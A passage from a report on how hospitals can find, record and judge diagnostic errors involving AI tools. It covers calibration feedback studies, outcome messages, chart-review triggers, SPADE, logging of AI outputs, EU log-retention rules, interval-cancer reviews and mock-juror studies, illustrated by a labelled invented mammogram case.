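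To measure calibration, Kuhn and colleagues converted confidence to the same scale as accuracy (0, 0.5 or 1) and took the gap between the two. A trainee who was very confident of a wrong diagnosis got the worst possible score, 1. The average gap was 0.46 with feedback and 0.42 without (p = 0.20). Overconfidence, which also counts the direction of the gap, was 0.15 with feedback and 0.22 without (p = 0.18). Neither difference was statistically significant, and both could easily be due to chance.

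In an unplanned analysis of only the cases that trainees had diagnosed correctly, the feedback group underrated itself more, by 0.35 compared with 0.25 (p = 0.013). Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made the trainees more cautious about all their diagnoses, including the correct ones. Feedback had appeared to help in an earlier experiment with easy cases, but those participants may simply have learned that they were usually right.

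Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result with chest X-rays in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*. They randomised 125 Dutch interns, of whom 116 finished. The interns diagnosed 20 X-rays and either received no feedback, were told whether they were right, or were given the correct diagnosis with an explanation. They then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

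| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Accuracy on the next 10 | Average confidence | Calibration (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | 0.19 |

R² measures how closely confidence and accuracy rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect fit. It is an imperfect measure of calibration because a group of interns who were all 20 points too confident could still score 1. The best group reached only 0.19. On the difficult X-rays, R² was 0.01 or 0.02 in every group, but the test included only two of these. Staal and colleagues could not tell whether the interns had become better judges of their own ability or just better at reading X-rays.

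Participants in both experiments got feedback immediately, and neither experiment involved AI. Doctors usually learn what happened to real patients late, one case at a time and without an explanation. Missed diagnoses also tend to involve harder cases. The trainees' null result is therefore probably the better guide to how an occasional message about a patient's outcome would affect a doctor's calibration.

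### One memorable patient

Besides helping with calibration, outcome feedback can keep clinicians from repeating the same mistake for years because they heard nothing and assumed they were right. Cifra, Sittig and Singh, in *Bridging the feedback gap*, propose that hospitals send outcomes through the electronic record in a structured format. Any member of the team now caring for the patient could send the message, and the recipient could read it when convenient. Joel Boggan, in BMJ's *The Electronic Health Record feedback journey of a thousand miles begins with* (2021), adds that routine messages would feel less accusatory than a call from a colleague.

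Learning one patient's outcome can change what a clinician does. It shows that an error is possible but gives almost no information about how often the error happens. One paramedic in the study by Wilson and colleagues learned that a patient had a clot in the lung and resolved always to consider this in people with back pain. This could save a life, but back pain is very common and a clot is rarely the cause, so a paramedic who became too worried about clots would send many people to hospital unnecessarily.

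Physicians told Strauss and colleagues that they mostly heard about deaths, complaints and lawsuits, although 18 of the 24 surveyed also wanted to hear about successes. Feedback can be discouraging. After seeing their Dx-Connect figures, one clinician concluded that they were poor at diagnosing pneumonia, and another wanted to be compared with colleagues to find out whether they needed a different line of work. Others distrusted the figures altogether, with some reason, since discharge diagnoses can be unreliable.

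Messages about every patient would soon become a burden. Boggan notes that clinicians already spend a lot of time on electronic notifications, and suggests letting them flag a limited number of patients to follow. That would reduce the number of messages but bring back the gap in the private lists. A reasonable compromise would be to send automatic messages about serious discrepancies, allow a few flags for patients the clinician is worried about, and put everything else in a periodic summary.

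### A message that includes the AI's output

Suppose the radiologist in the invented case learns from an ordinary outcome message that the woman whose mammogram he read as normal in March last year has breast cancer. This tells him something about his diagnosis but nothing about the AI, because the message doesn't include the AI's score. The cancer may be a reason to trust low scores less if the AI gave the mammogram a low score and he agreed, but it is a reason to take high scores more seriously if the AI gave it a high score and he overrode it. After 14 months, he is unlikely to remember which score the AI gave.

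LOOP, Dx-Connect and the ambulance schemes do not include the recommendation of a diagnostic AI in their feedback. A message that did would need to contain:

- the original examination, its date and a link to the images or notes
- the AI's exact output at the time, including the software version, and whether the clinician saw it before or after reaching a diagnosis
- the clinician's decision, and whether it followed the AI fully, partly or not at all
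- the later finding, its date and the strength of the evidence, since a biopsy counts for more than a billing code
- an independent opinion on whether the disease was detectable at the time
- the number of similar AI outputs, how many have proved wrong so far, and how many are still too recent to judge.

It is easy to overlook whether the clinician saw the output. In Nairobi, clinicians could leave AI Consult's yellow advice unopened, and leaving advice unread is different from rejecting it. The opinion on whether the cancer was detectable earlier matters because many late cancers, including most of those with low AI scores in the Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues, showed nothing on the earlier images that would have justified a callback. Without that opinion, the radiologist might lose trust in a score that was reasonable for the image.

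For the invented case, with equally invented numbers, the message might read:

> You read this mammogram as normal on 4 March last year. The AI tool (version 4) had scored it 3 out of 10 and marked nothing. The score was on your screen before you decided. Fourteen months later, a biopsy at another hospital confirmed breast cancer. Two radiologists re-read the March images without knowing the outcome and found no reason for a callback. Version 4 has scored 8,000 examinations at 3 or lower. We know of six later cancers among them, but 3,000 of the women have not yet completed two years of follow-up.

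The last two sentences help prevent overreaction. Six known cancers in 8,000 examinations is fewer than one in 1,000, and the radiologist can see that the number may still rise. He would also need to hear about high scores he overrode that turned out to be right. Otherwise, he would learn only about low scores that turned out to be wrong.

A hospital can write such a message only if it kept the AI's output and can connect it to a diagnosis made elsewhere, and even then it may hesitate to send the message. Of the 40 British schemes, 18 named patient confidentiality and other rules on data sharing as a barrier, and Boggan warns that clinicians may withhold messages for fear of legal consequences. That fear would probably be greater if the message recorded that a doctor had overridden a correct AI warning. Boggan suggests using a protected local database and wording messages as invitations to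 review the case. This approach would suit messages about AI output particularly well.

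## Finding the error and rebuilding the record of the decision

A hospital that waits for reports of missed diagnoses will hear about only some of them. It can also search its records for patients whose later course doesn't fit the first diagnosis. Such a search can reveal an error without showing whether an AI tool contributed to it. To find that out, the hospital needs a record, saved months or years earlier, of what the tool produced and what the clinician did next.

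### Electronic triggers and chart review

An electronic trigger is a rule that a computer applies to patient records to pick out possible misdiagnoses. Khan and colleagues describe one common trigger, an unexpected return to the emergency department. Others are a move to intensive care soon after admission to an ordinary ward and a death within a set number of days. Someone still has to read each selected chart and decide whether a doctor missed something.

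Six physicians at a San Francisco hospital looked for diagnostic errors in a year of early readmissions, as Raffel, Kantor and colleagues describe in *Prevalence and characterisation of diagnostic error among 7-day all-cause hospital medicine readmissions*. Of 7,507 discharges in 2018, 391 led to an unplanned readmission within seven days, and the physicians reviewed 376 of these. Two physicians read each chart independently, using an 11-question form and only the information available during the first stay. They then compared answers and took any disagreements to the whole group.

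The two reviewers found a diagnostic error in 21 of the 376 cases (5.6%). They initially agreed on 95.5% of cases, but mostly on cases with no error. They initially disagreed on four of the 21 errors (19%), compared with 13 of the other 355 cases (3.7%). So even with a standard form, whether a case counts as an error depends partly on who reviews the chart.

The physicians reviewed about 18 cases, each twice, for every error they found. They didn't review any patients who weren't readmitted, so it isn't clear that early readmission is an efficient trigger for review. In the Swiss record review by Marx and colleagues, 15% of medical inpatients had a diagnostic error, nearly three times the San Francisco figure. Different definitions and methods probably explain much of the gap.

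In 19 of the 21 cases, the reviewers also spoke to a clinician who had discharged the patient, to learn what the chart did not show. After an AI-assisted decision, such a conversation might reveal that the clinician had relied on the software, but it would help much less if the decision concerned a mammogram from 14 months ago.

Triggers also identify only a narrow range of errors, as Mahajan, Singh and colleagues acknowledge in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*. A return-visit trigger, for example, misses any misdiagnosed patient who never comes back.

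### Comparing the first diagnosis with the later one

A more direct approach is to check whether the diagnosis changed. Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, partly automated this check for 1,204 patients from four Swiss emergency departments. The patients came from a trial of a computerised diagnostic aid, so doctors had made some of the diagnoses with software support.

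The researchers took the first diagnosis from the emergency department's letter and the diagnosis 14 days later from hospital letters or family doctors' notes. Two physicians translated both into codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, which is organized as a tree. Subtypes of high blood pressure share a small branch, while heart and lung diseases are on separate large ones. Software then counted the steps along the tree from the first code to the second.

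Physicians who compared the diagnoses by hand found 101 real discrepancies. When the software flagged every pair of codes at least two steps apart, it caught all 101 but also flagged 162 pairs that were not real discrepancies. Reviewers would have had to read 263 charts instead of 1,204. A cut-off of five steps caught 90% of the discrepancies and wrongly flagged 10% of the other cases.

Most of the 162 false flags were reasonable. In 88 cases the later diagnosis was just more precise, and in 60 the patient had developed a complication that nobody could have foreseen. In the other 14, the two diagnoses meant the same thing.

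The perfect detection rate relied on codes that physicians had assigned carefully for research. Only the comparison of codes was automatic, and billing codes may work less well. The software also had no way to find discrepancies among the 303 patients who had no documented care after they left the emergency department, and the researchers assumed that these patients' diagnoses had not changed. If discrepancies were as common among them as among the other 901, there would be about 34 more. The true number is probably lower, because people who recover tend not to see a doctor.

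A language model could take over the coding. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* notes that existing AI trigger tools flag many charts with nothing wrong in them, and proposes screening in stages. A language model would first extract the diagnoses from the text. A second check would drop cases where the later disease could not plausibly explain the earlier symptoms, and other AI tools would then narrow the list further.

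A changed diagnosis is not necessarily an error. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, compared the two diagnoses by hand for 515 patients at another Swiss hospital and found a discrepancy in 10.1%. They did not count cases where the emergency doctor could not reasonably have identified the later diagnosis. This was often hard to judge. The lead investigator needed help from two senior physicians with 134 cases, and in 33 of those the two disagreed and called in a third.

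### SPADE, step by step

A method called SPADE estimates how many misdiagnoses led to harm, and it does not require anyone to read a chart. Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018), in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*, explain it using dizziness and stroke as an example.

1. **Pair a symptom with a disease.** The disease should be dangerous, get worse quickly without treatment and sometimes begin with a symptom that looks harmless. Some strokes begin with dizziness that resembles an inner ear problem.
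2. **Look back from the disease.** Analysts take all stroke admissions and count the earlier emergency visits after which the patient went home. Newman-Toker and colleagues did this in their study of missed strokes, where the clustering of dizziness visits shortly before the admission suggested a real link.
3. **Look forward from the symptom.** Analysts take everyone who went home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness and count later stroke admissions. They also count heart attacks as a check. If those rise too, the dizzy patients may just be sicker than other people.
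4. **Subtract the expected rate.** Some people with harmless dizziness will have an unrelated stroke within the month, so only the excess suggests misdiagnosis.

Under AHRQ's *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE) Research Tool User Guide* (2025), analysts subtract the admission rate for days 91 to 360, scaled to 30 days, from the rate for the first 30 days. Suppose 50,000 people go home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness, 100 of them have a stroke within 30 days, and another 270 have one between days 91 and 360. The later period is nine times as long, so the expected number is 270/9 = 30 strokes per 30 days. The excess is 70 strokes, or 14 per 10,000 visits.

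In *Missed acute myocardial infarction in the emergency department*, Sharp, Baecker and colleagues applied SPADE to heart attacks in a large US health system. Looking back from 44,473 heart attack admissions, they estimated that 574 (1.3%) followed a missed diagnosis in a patient with chest pain or breathlessness. Looking forward, they found 508 heart attack admissions within 30 days of 325,088 discharges for those symptoms, or about one in 640. These cases are so rare that reading the chart of everyone sent home with chest pain would be an impractical way for a hospital to find them.

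SPADE estimates how many harmful outcomes followed a misdiagnosis, but it can't identify which ones did. In the dizziness example, the estimate is about 70 of the 100 early strokes. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend at least 50 to 100 harmful outcomes per analysis, so the method is far too coarse to give feedback to a single doctor.

SPADE also undercounts errors, because it detects only those that led to harm. Fewer than one in five people with a minor or temporary stroke have a major one within 90 days, so there may be at least five missed diagnoses for every one that SPADE detects. It also misses patients who return to a different hospital, unless the data cover the whole region. In one regional study that Liberman and Newman-Toker cite, 37% of patients with a missed brain haemorrhage returned to a different hospital.

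Slow diseases such as diabetes and cancer are a poor fit for pairing symptoms with later diagnoses. The woman in the invented case had no symptom at her screening appointment to pair with the cancer. Only the look-back step makes sense for her, which would mean starting from the cancer diagnosis and searching records that cover both hospitals for an earlier normal mammogram.

For faster diseases, SPADE could help evaluate an AI tool. Among dizzy patients whom doctors sent home, a hospital could calculate the excess of strokes separately for those the AI had rated low risk and those sent home despite a high-risk rating. Without saved AI outputs, the hospital can only compare the years before and after it installed the tool, and many other things may have changed in between.

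### Eight things to save

Once a search has found an error, a reviewer needs eight pieces of information to connect it to the AI. The table lists them for the invented mammogram, with a few more invented details.

| What the hospital saved | In the invented case | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The four images sent to the software on 4 March | Did the AI score the right images, and all of them? |
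| Model version | Version 4 | Would today's software have given the same score? |
| Threshold | A second radiologist reads only examinations scored 10 | Did the hospital's rule, applied correctly, remove the second reader? |
| Output | 3 out of 10, nothing marked | Did the radiologist agree with the AI or override it? |
| Time displayed | Before he recorded his reading | Could the score have influenced him? |
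| Whether he opened it | Score visible, detailed view unopened | How much of the output did he see? |
| His view before and after | Only the view after | Did the score change his mind? |
| Final decision | Normal, no callback | Did he miss the cancer, or did the wrong letter go out? |

Running the old images through the current software is a poor substitute for the saved score, because an update can move individual cancers into or out of the top score, as Larsen and colleagues found. If the woman's March images scored 10 today, that would not show the radiologist had ignored a warning.

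The AI's input matters because a risk score can be low for reasons other than the patient's condition. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record called MedLog and reports tests of it in four clinical projects. One of them used BEACON, an AI tool that warns intensive care staff in Bern when a patient's circulation or breathing is likely to fail. The logs showed that BEACON's risk estimate fell as the patient's last laboratory results aged from under two hours to over 22. This happened even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, and nobody at the bedside could have noticed it. A reviewer who saw only the low score might conclude that the patient had looked stable.

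MedLog covers most of the eight items. Each use of the AI creates a record with nine fields, including the time, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs and the outputs. For large files such as mammograms, the record can simply refer to the stored images. Outcomes can be added later under the same event number, so a cancer found after 14 months could be added to the entry from March.

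A person or a program still has to supply the outcome. DEPLOYR, a system built at Stanford, does this automatically for predictions about Stanford's patients. It stores each prediction with its inputs and time, then later searches the hospital's record for the outcome, such as whether the patient was back in hospital within 30 days (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, *DEPLOYR*, 2023). It would not find the result of a biopsy done at another hospital unless the two hospitals shared data.

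The clinician's view before seeing the AI's output is the hardest item to get. MedLog has no dedicated field for it, and in many workflows it never exists. If the score is already on the screen when the radiologist opens the images, he can't form an opinion without it. AI Consult in Nairobi captures this view with almost no extra work, because clinicians enter a diagnosis before the software checks it. A screening hospital could ask radiologists to record a reading before it reveals the score, but that would take extra time on thousands of normal mammograms. Doing this for a random sample would take less time and still show how often the score changes a reading.

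*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a prototype that saves the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option. A reviewer can then go through a missed diagnosis step by step, though the system has been tried only on past cases. *ClinGuard* (2026), another prototype, adds protection against tampering. Its records include the information the software received and who had to sign off, and each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later changes can be detected. This is useful because people have the strongest motive to edit a record after the patient has come to harm.

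### Six months of logs, 14 months of waiting

None of this helps if the hospital has deleted the log by the time the patient's outcome is known. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

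Keeping logs for six months is long enough for a missed stroke or a clot in the lung, but too short for many cancers, including more than half of those in the *Real-world performance* study. In the invented case, a hospital that kept its logs for the minimum period would have deleted the score eight months before the woman felt the lump. Arguably, a screening tool's logs should be kept for at least the two years between examinations, but a busy IT department may just delete them after six months.

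Patients can have far longer to make a claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It gives people three years to sue the manufacturer of a defective product, from when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. So a patient could still have a claim many years after the hospital was free to delete the log that might support or refute it.

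Storing records is costly for some tools. BEACON produced 223,840 MedLog records for 212 patients in 114 days, or more than 1,000 per patient. MedLog therefore lets hospitals save detailed records only for a random sample of cases or for those that look risky. This is sensible in intensive care, but a rule based on risk would tend to skip mammograms with a score of 3, which a hospital needs when it investigates missed cancers. A screening tool produces only about one score per examination, and the hospital has to store the images anyway, so there seems little reason to delete the scores before the patient's right to claim has expired.

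### Why a late miss rarely becomes an incident report

Hospitals can also report errors to outside organisations, which can spot problems that affect many sites. ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, has run a reporting network for medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it extended the network to cover errors by AI tools. Clinicians can report any error to which an AI tool may have contributed, including errors caught before they reached a patient, and don't have to prove that the tool was at fault. ECRI investigates, tells the clinician what it found, and warns manufacturers and regulators if it identifies a hazard.

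According to ECRI, the US has no central system that tracks how often AI tools in healthcare produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, a striking share for people whose job is largely to know about errors. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and selective to give an error rate.

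A late missed diagnosis is particularly unlikely to be reported as an AI error. In the invented case, the doctor at the second hospital sees a new cancer and probably doesn't know that software scored an earlier mammogram. The woman knows she got a normal result, but she is more likely to blame the radiologist than a tool she may never have heard of.

The first radiologist has the best chance of making the connection, if he hears about the cancer at all. Even then, the case doesn't look like a device failure, because the software didn't crash or show an error message, a score of 3 is an ordinary output, and every screening tool misses some cancers. The radiologist also missed this cancer, so a report about the tool would draw attention to his own reading. ECRI (2026) ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its top ten patient safety concerns for the year, and a culture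 of blame eighth.

Errors that are visible immediately are much easier to report. If software that writes up consultations adds a drug that nobody mentioned, the doctor can spot it within minutes, because she was there. These programs, called ambient scribes, were the AI tools ECRI's respondents encountered most often (37%). A reporting network that depends on people noticing errors will therefore probably receive many reports about invented drugs and few about missed cancers discovered a year later, even if the missed cancers do more harm.

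Whoever holds the linked records is better placed than an individual radiologist to report late misses. If cancers after low AI scores became twice as common following a software update, that would be worth reporting, but no radiologist could see the increase from their own cases alone.

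## Judging what part the AI played

A good record of an AI-assisted decision shows what the software produced and what the clinician did next, but not whether the output changed the decision. If a radiologist misses a cancer after a low AI score, the score may have misled him, or the cancer may have been so faint that he would have missed it without the software. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites published work on clots in the lung in which responsibility for 12 missed diagnoses remained unclear.

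### Five histories of one missed cancer

If the cancer in the invented case was visible on the March mammogram, the late diagnosis could have happened in at least five ways, each needing a different remedy. The details of the case change from row to row.

| What happened | In the invented case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was wrong and the clinician followed it | The score of 3 reassured the radiologist, who would otherwise have called the woman back | A more sensitive tool, or a reading before the score appears |
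| The AI was wrong, but the clinician would have missed the disease anyway | He would have read the images as normal without any score | A better test, such as an MRI scan for some women |
| The AI was right and the clinician overrode it | The score was 10, with a mark on the tumour, but he took it for a scar | A second opinion before anyone dismisses a high score, and fewer false alarms |
| The clinician never opened the output | The score was 10, but he didn't open the window that showed it | A display that is hard to miss |
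| The diagnosis was right and the follow-up failed | He called her back, but the letter went to her old address | Someone who checks that every callback takes place |

Whether the AI misled the radiologist or the radiologist would have missed the cancer anyway, the record shows a score of 3 followed by a normal reading. Hiding the score until after the reading would help only in the first case.

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, told AJMC (2026) that in his team's work, mistaken AI output could cause some radiologists to misread cases they had read correctly without AI. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

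A hospital that misjudges the AI's part in a misdiagnosis can make things worse. If a radiologist overrode a correct AI result and the hospital blames the software, it may replace a tool that worked. If the AI misled the radiologist and the hospital responds by telling everyone to pay more attention to the AI, it will probably cause more misses of the same kind.

### Would the radiologist have missed it anyway?

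The natural test is whether the error would have happened without the AI's output, but a reviewer first has to decide what "without" means. At the invented hospital, the score of 3 showed the radiologist a reassuring number and also removed the second reader. Suppose each radiologist had a 60% chance of missing this cancer, independently of the other, and either could have the woman called back. Two readers would both miss it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the low score would have raised the risk of a miss from 36% to 60% even if the radiologist ignored it. Real radiologists tend to miss the same faint cancers, so the true increase would be smaller.

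In 2000 the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published an analysis of a quantity called the probability of necessity. For a missed diagnosis that followed wrong AI advice, it is the probability that the clinician would have caught the disease without that advice. Under two conditions, it has a simple formula:

probability of necessity = (p1 − p0) / p1

Here p1 is the share of cases that clinicians miss when the AI's advice is wrong, and p0 is the share they miss unaided. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice on 100 cancers and radiologists miss 30 of them. Without the AI, they would have missed 18. If those 18 are all among the 30, the other 12 misses happened because of the advice. The probability of necessity is then 12/30, or (0.30 − 0.18)/0.30 = 0.4.

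The formula requires that exposure to the wrong advice is as good as random. But AI tools tend to fail on images that radiologists also find difficult. If a hospital takes p0 from unaided readings of ordinary cancers, the figure will be too low and the AI will get too much of the blame. If radiologists working alone would have missed 27% of the cancers that the AI got wrong, rather than 18%, the probability of necessity would be only 0.1.

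A randomised trial such as MASAI could allow a fair comparison. After the trial, researchers would run the same software on the control group's images, identify the cancers it would have got wrong, and compare how often radiologists missed such cancers in each group. One trial might not include enough of these cancers for a precise answer.

The formula also requires that wrong advice never prevents a miss. But Moshina and colleagues point out that a mark on the wrong part of the breast may lead to a callback at which doctors find the real cancer elsewhere. If wrong advice led doctors to find 5 of the 18 cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, only 13 of the 30 misses would have happened without it. The advice would then have caused the other 17, and the probability of necessity would be 0.57. Without this condition, 0.4 is only a lower limit, and Tian and Pearl's upper limit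 for these numbers is 1.

Even a correct figure of 0.4 describes the 30 missed cancers as a group. It means that the advice made the difference in 12 of them, without identifying the 12. Splitting the same 100 cancers by how visible they were shows how much the average can hide:

| Cancers with wrong AI advice | Missed with the advice | Missed unaided | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
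| 50 obvious | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 50 faint | 20 | 17 | 0.15 |
| All 100 | 30 | 18 | 0.4 |

Almost every radiologist finds an obvious cancer unaided, so if one misses it after the AI gives a low score, the score is a likely cause. Missing a faint cancer is weaker evidence that the AI played a part, because radiologists often miss faint cancers with or without it.

This matters in court because, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a claimant in England must prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. If the case depended on whether the AI's advice caused the cancer to be missed, two experts could use the same data and disagree. An expert who used the average for all 100 cancers would say that it probably didn't, while one who used only the obvious cancers would say that it almost certainly did.

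Dividing the cancers further, for example by breast density or the radiologist's experience, brings the estimate closer to the individual case, but the groups soon become too small for a reliable estimate. Nobody can observe how the radiologist would have read the images without the AI. The closest evidence is a reading saved before the score appeared. If that reading was already normal, the score can't have caused that judgment, though a correct score might still have changed the radiologist's mind.

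### Four studies of interval cancers

A reviewer also needs to know whether the cancer was visible. To find out, researchers re-examine the screening images of women who later had an interval cancer, and many now also run an AI tool on them. Subelack and colleagues did both, as did Moshina and colleagues. In the ARIES study, Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) ran a tool on 306,839 UK examinations (*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*). The original radiologists had AI in only one of the four studies below.

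| Study | AI in use at the original reading? | What radiologists saw later | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subelack and colleagues, Switzerland, 119 cancers | No | Signs that warranted further tests in 37 (31%) | Scored 30 (25%) at 50 or more out of 100 |
| Moshina and colleagues, Norway, 46 cancers | No | An obvious cancer in 8 (17%) | Gave 17 (37%) the top score and marked the right spot in 16 (35%) |
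| Oberije and colleagues, UK, 379 cancers | No | No new reading | Flagged 152 (40%) |
| *Real-world performance*, US, 18 cancers | Yes | A check of the AI's marks only | Marked the cancer in 3 (17%) |

The share of cancers that AI could have caught is smaller than the last column suggests, as the Swiss data show. Of the 37 potentially missed cancers, the original radiologists had already discussed 23 at a meeting, and they had sent 15 of those women for further tests, including some biopsies. In these 15 cases, the reading had raised suspicion but the follow-up had wrongly cleared the woman. The AI gave 19 of the 37 a score of 50 or more, but the radiologists had already discussed 14 of those 19, so a flag at that level would have brought only five new cases to the meeting.

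Subelack and colleagues also see promise in the 82 cancers with no visible sign, because the AI scored 11 of them (13.4%) at 50 or more. But they report the same percentage for women without breast cancer, so these high scores could be false alarms in women who happened to develop cancer later. Without the tumours' locations, the researchers could not check whether the AI had marked the right place.

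Moshina and colleagues did have the locations of the AI's marks, on tomosynthesis mammograms, which show the breast in thin layers. The AI marked the right spot in 16 of the 46 cancers, but in six of those the radiologists saw nothing they considered significant there. That leaves 10 cancers (22%) that a radiologist could plausibly have caught with the AI's help. In one 57-year-old woman, the later reviewers saw an obvious mass. The AI had scored her examination 8, an intermediate risk, but had marked a different spot. A reviewer with only the score might wrongly conclude that the AI had spotted the cancer.

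The UK study doesn't record where on the image the tool suspected cancer, because the tool only recommends whether to call the woman back. The study's headline figure is 41.2% rather than 40% because Oberije and colleagues, several of whom work for the developer, gave its three screening centres equal weight. They acknowledge that a flag doesn't guarantee that a radiologist will find the cancer, but they consider earlier results encouraging. In a previous study, the same system flagged about 25% of interval cancers, and sites that then used it as an additional reader found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 examinations. So radiologists can find some of the cancers flagged on old images, but the flag rate alone doesn't show how many.

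*Real-world performance* is the only one of the four papers with any evidence on how clinicians responded to the AI. The 18 cancers it examines came from 24,427 screened women, most of whom had no earlier breast surgery or biopsy clip. In three cases, the AI had marked the cancer and the radiologist, who could see the mark, did not call the woman back. In these cases the radiologist probably overrode a correct output. In seven others the AI had marked a different part of the breast, and in eight it had given a low score. The study can't show how often the output misled the radiologist in those 15 cases, or how many of the cancers were visible.

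The three overrides look less careless given how often the AI raised false alarms. All three examinations had an intermediate score. Among women without earlier surgery or a clip, only 1.1% of examinations with that score involved cancer, so a radiologist who dismissed such a mark would nearly always have been right.

The US researchers argue that studies of old images exaggerate the value of AI because they assume that a mark would have led to a callback. This criticism is fair, but three out of 18 is not a good measure of how often marks help, because any cancer that a radiologist found thanks to a mark was detected at screening and so is not among the 18. The group's earlier comparison of the periods before and after the AI was introduced is better support, since it found no significant change in cancer detection.

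### Hindsight bias in the review

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an earlier decision as more obviously wrong once the outcome is known. When a radiologist knows where the tumour was, a faint shadow in that spot looks like a sign of cancer. A systematic review that Moshina and colleagues cite found that between 4% and 40% of interval cancers counted as missed, depending on the review method. The reported share of missed cancers therefore means little unless readers know how the reviewers worked.

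A hospital can reduce the bias by not telling reviewers the outcome. In the Swiss study, three radiologists first read each image independently, without knowing where the cancer had appeared. The researchers mixed in 90 randomly chosen normal mammograms so the readers could not assume there was always something to find. The Norwegian reviewers knew where the cancer was but didn't see the AI's scores. They also worked in the programme they were reviewing, which might have made them more lenient.

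The informed Norwegian reviewers called 17% of cancers obvious, while the blinded Swiss reviewers called 31% suspicious. The lower Norwegian figure doesn't mean that blinding fails, because the Norwegian reviewers put subtle but significant signs in a separate category. Adding those cases brings their total to 39%.

Blinding doesn't remove all bias, because reviewers can still guess the purpose of the review. The Swiss radiologists received 90 normal mammograms and 242 from women with interval cancers (the AI could process only 119 of these), so almost three-quarters of the images came from women who later had cancer. In ordinary screening, the share is around one in 100. The readers seem to have become more suspicious. Among the 82 cancers with no visible sign, the original radiologists had discussed 8 and the later ones discussed 27, although the later panel also had an extra reader who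 could trigger a discussion. Adding several hundred normal images would make the review more realistic, and it should report how many healthy women the panel would have called back alongside how many cancers it found.

An AI mark on the eventual tumour looks like a clear warning when it is the only mark the reviewer sees. The reviewer should also see the marks the tool made on other women's images that day, because most of those marks would have been false alarms.

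The AI output should come from the software version in use at the time, since a present-day model doesn't show what the clinician saw. In the Swiss, Norwegian and UK studies, the original radiologists saw no AI output.

For a serious case, a hospital could combine these remedies with the counterfactual test. It could mix the March mammogram in with several hundred others and give them to 20 radiologists who don't know the outcome. Ten would see the original AI outputs and ten would not. If six of the ten with the outputs missed the cancer and three of the ten without them did, the probability of necessity for this image would be about (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5. With only 20 readers, the estimate would be very rough, and it would describe radiologists in general rather than the one who read the mammogram in March.

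Few hospitals have the resources to do this often. In the invented case, the two radiologists who re-read the March images found no reason for a callback. The cancer was most likely not detectable on those images. If so, none of the five histories applies, and there was no missed diagnosis.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Courts also try to judge the decision rather than the outcome. Berz explains that under English law, a doctor who makes the wrong choice is negligent only if the choice was unreasonable. A doctor who followed a practice accepted by a responsible body of colleagues has a good defence, provided the practice has a logical basis. In Berz's view, a doctor does not automatically have a duty to follow an AI tool that outperforms the average doctor. Courts can also draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records under its control, such as a hospital that deleted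 the AI's output.

Ordinary people seem to give the AI's output a lot of weight. Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants read about either a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer, in groups of 652 and 682 (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*). The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI.

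In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios, reports the 72.9% and the equivalent figure for the lung cancer case, 78.7%. The rise from 56% to 72.9% is much larger than chance would explain. With roughly 130 people in each group, the fall from 56% to 50% could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that a mistaken AI protects a radiologist who agrees with it.

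The higher figure may not reflect prejudice, since a correct flag shows that the bleed was detectable and that the radiologist had a warning. But a warning is weaker evidence of a bleed when the tool often raises false alarms, and a juror who assumes that AI is nearly always right will give it too much weight. Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more favourable to the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling them how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

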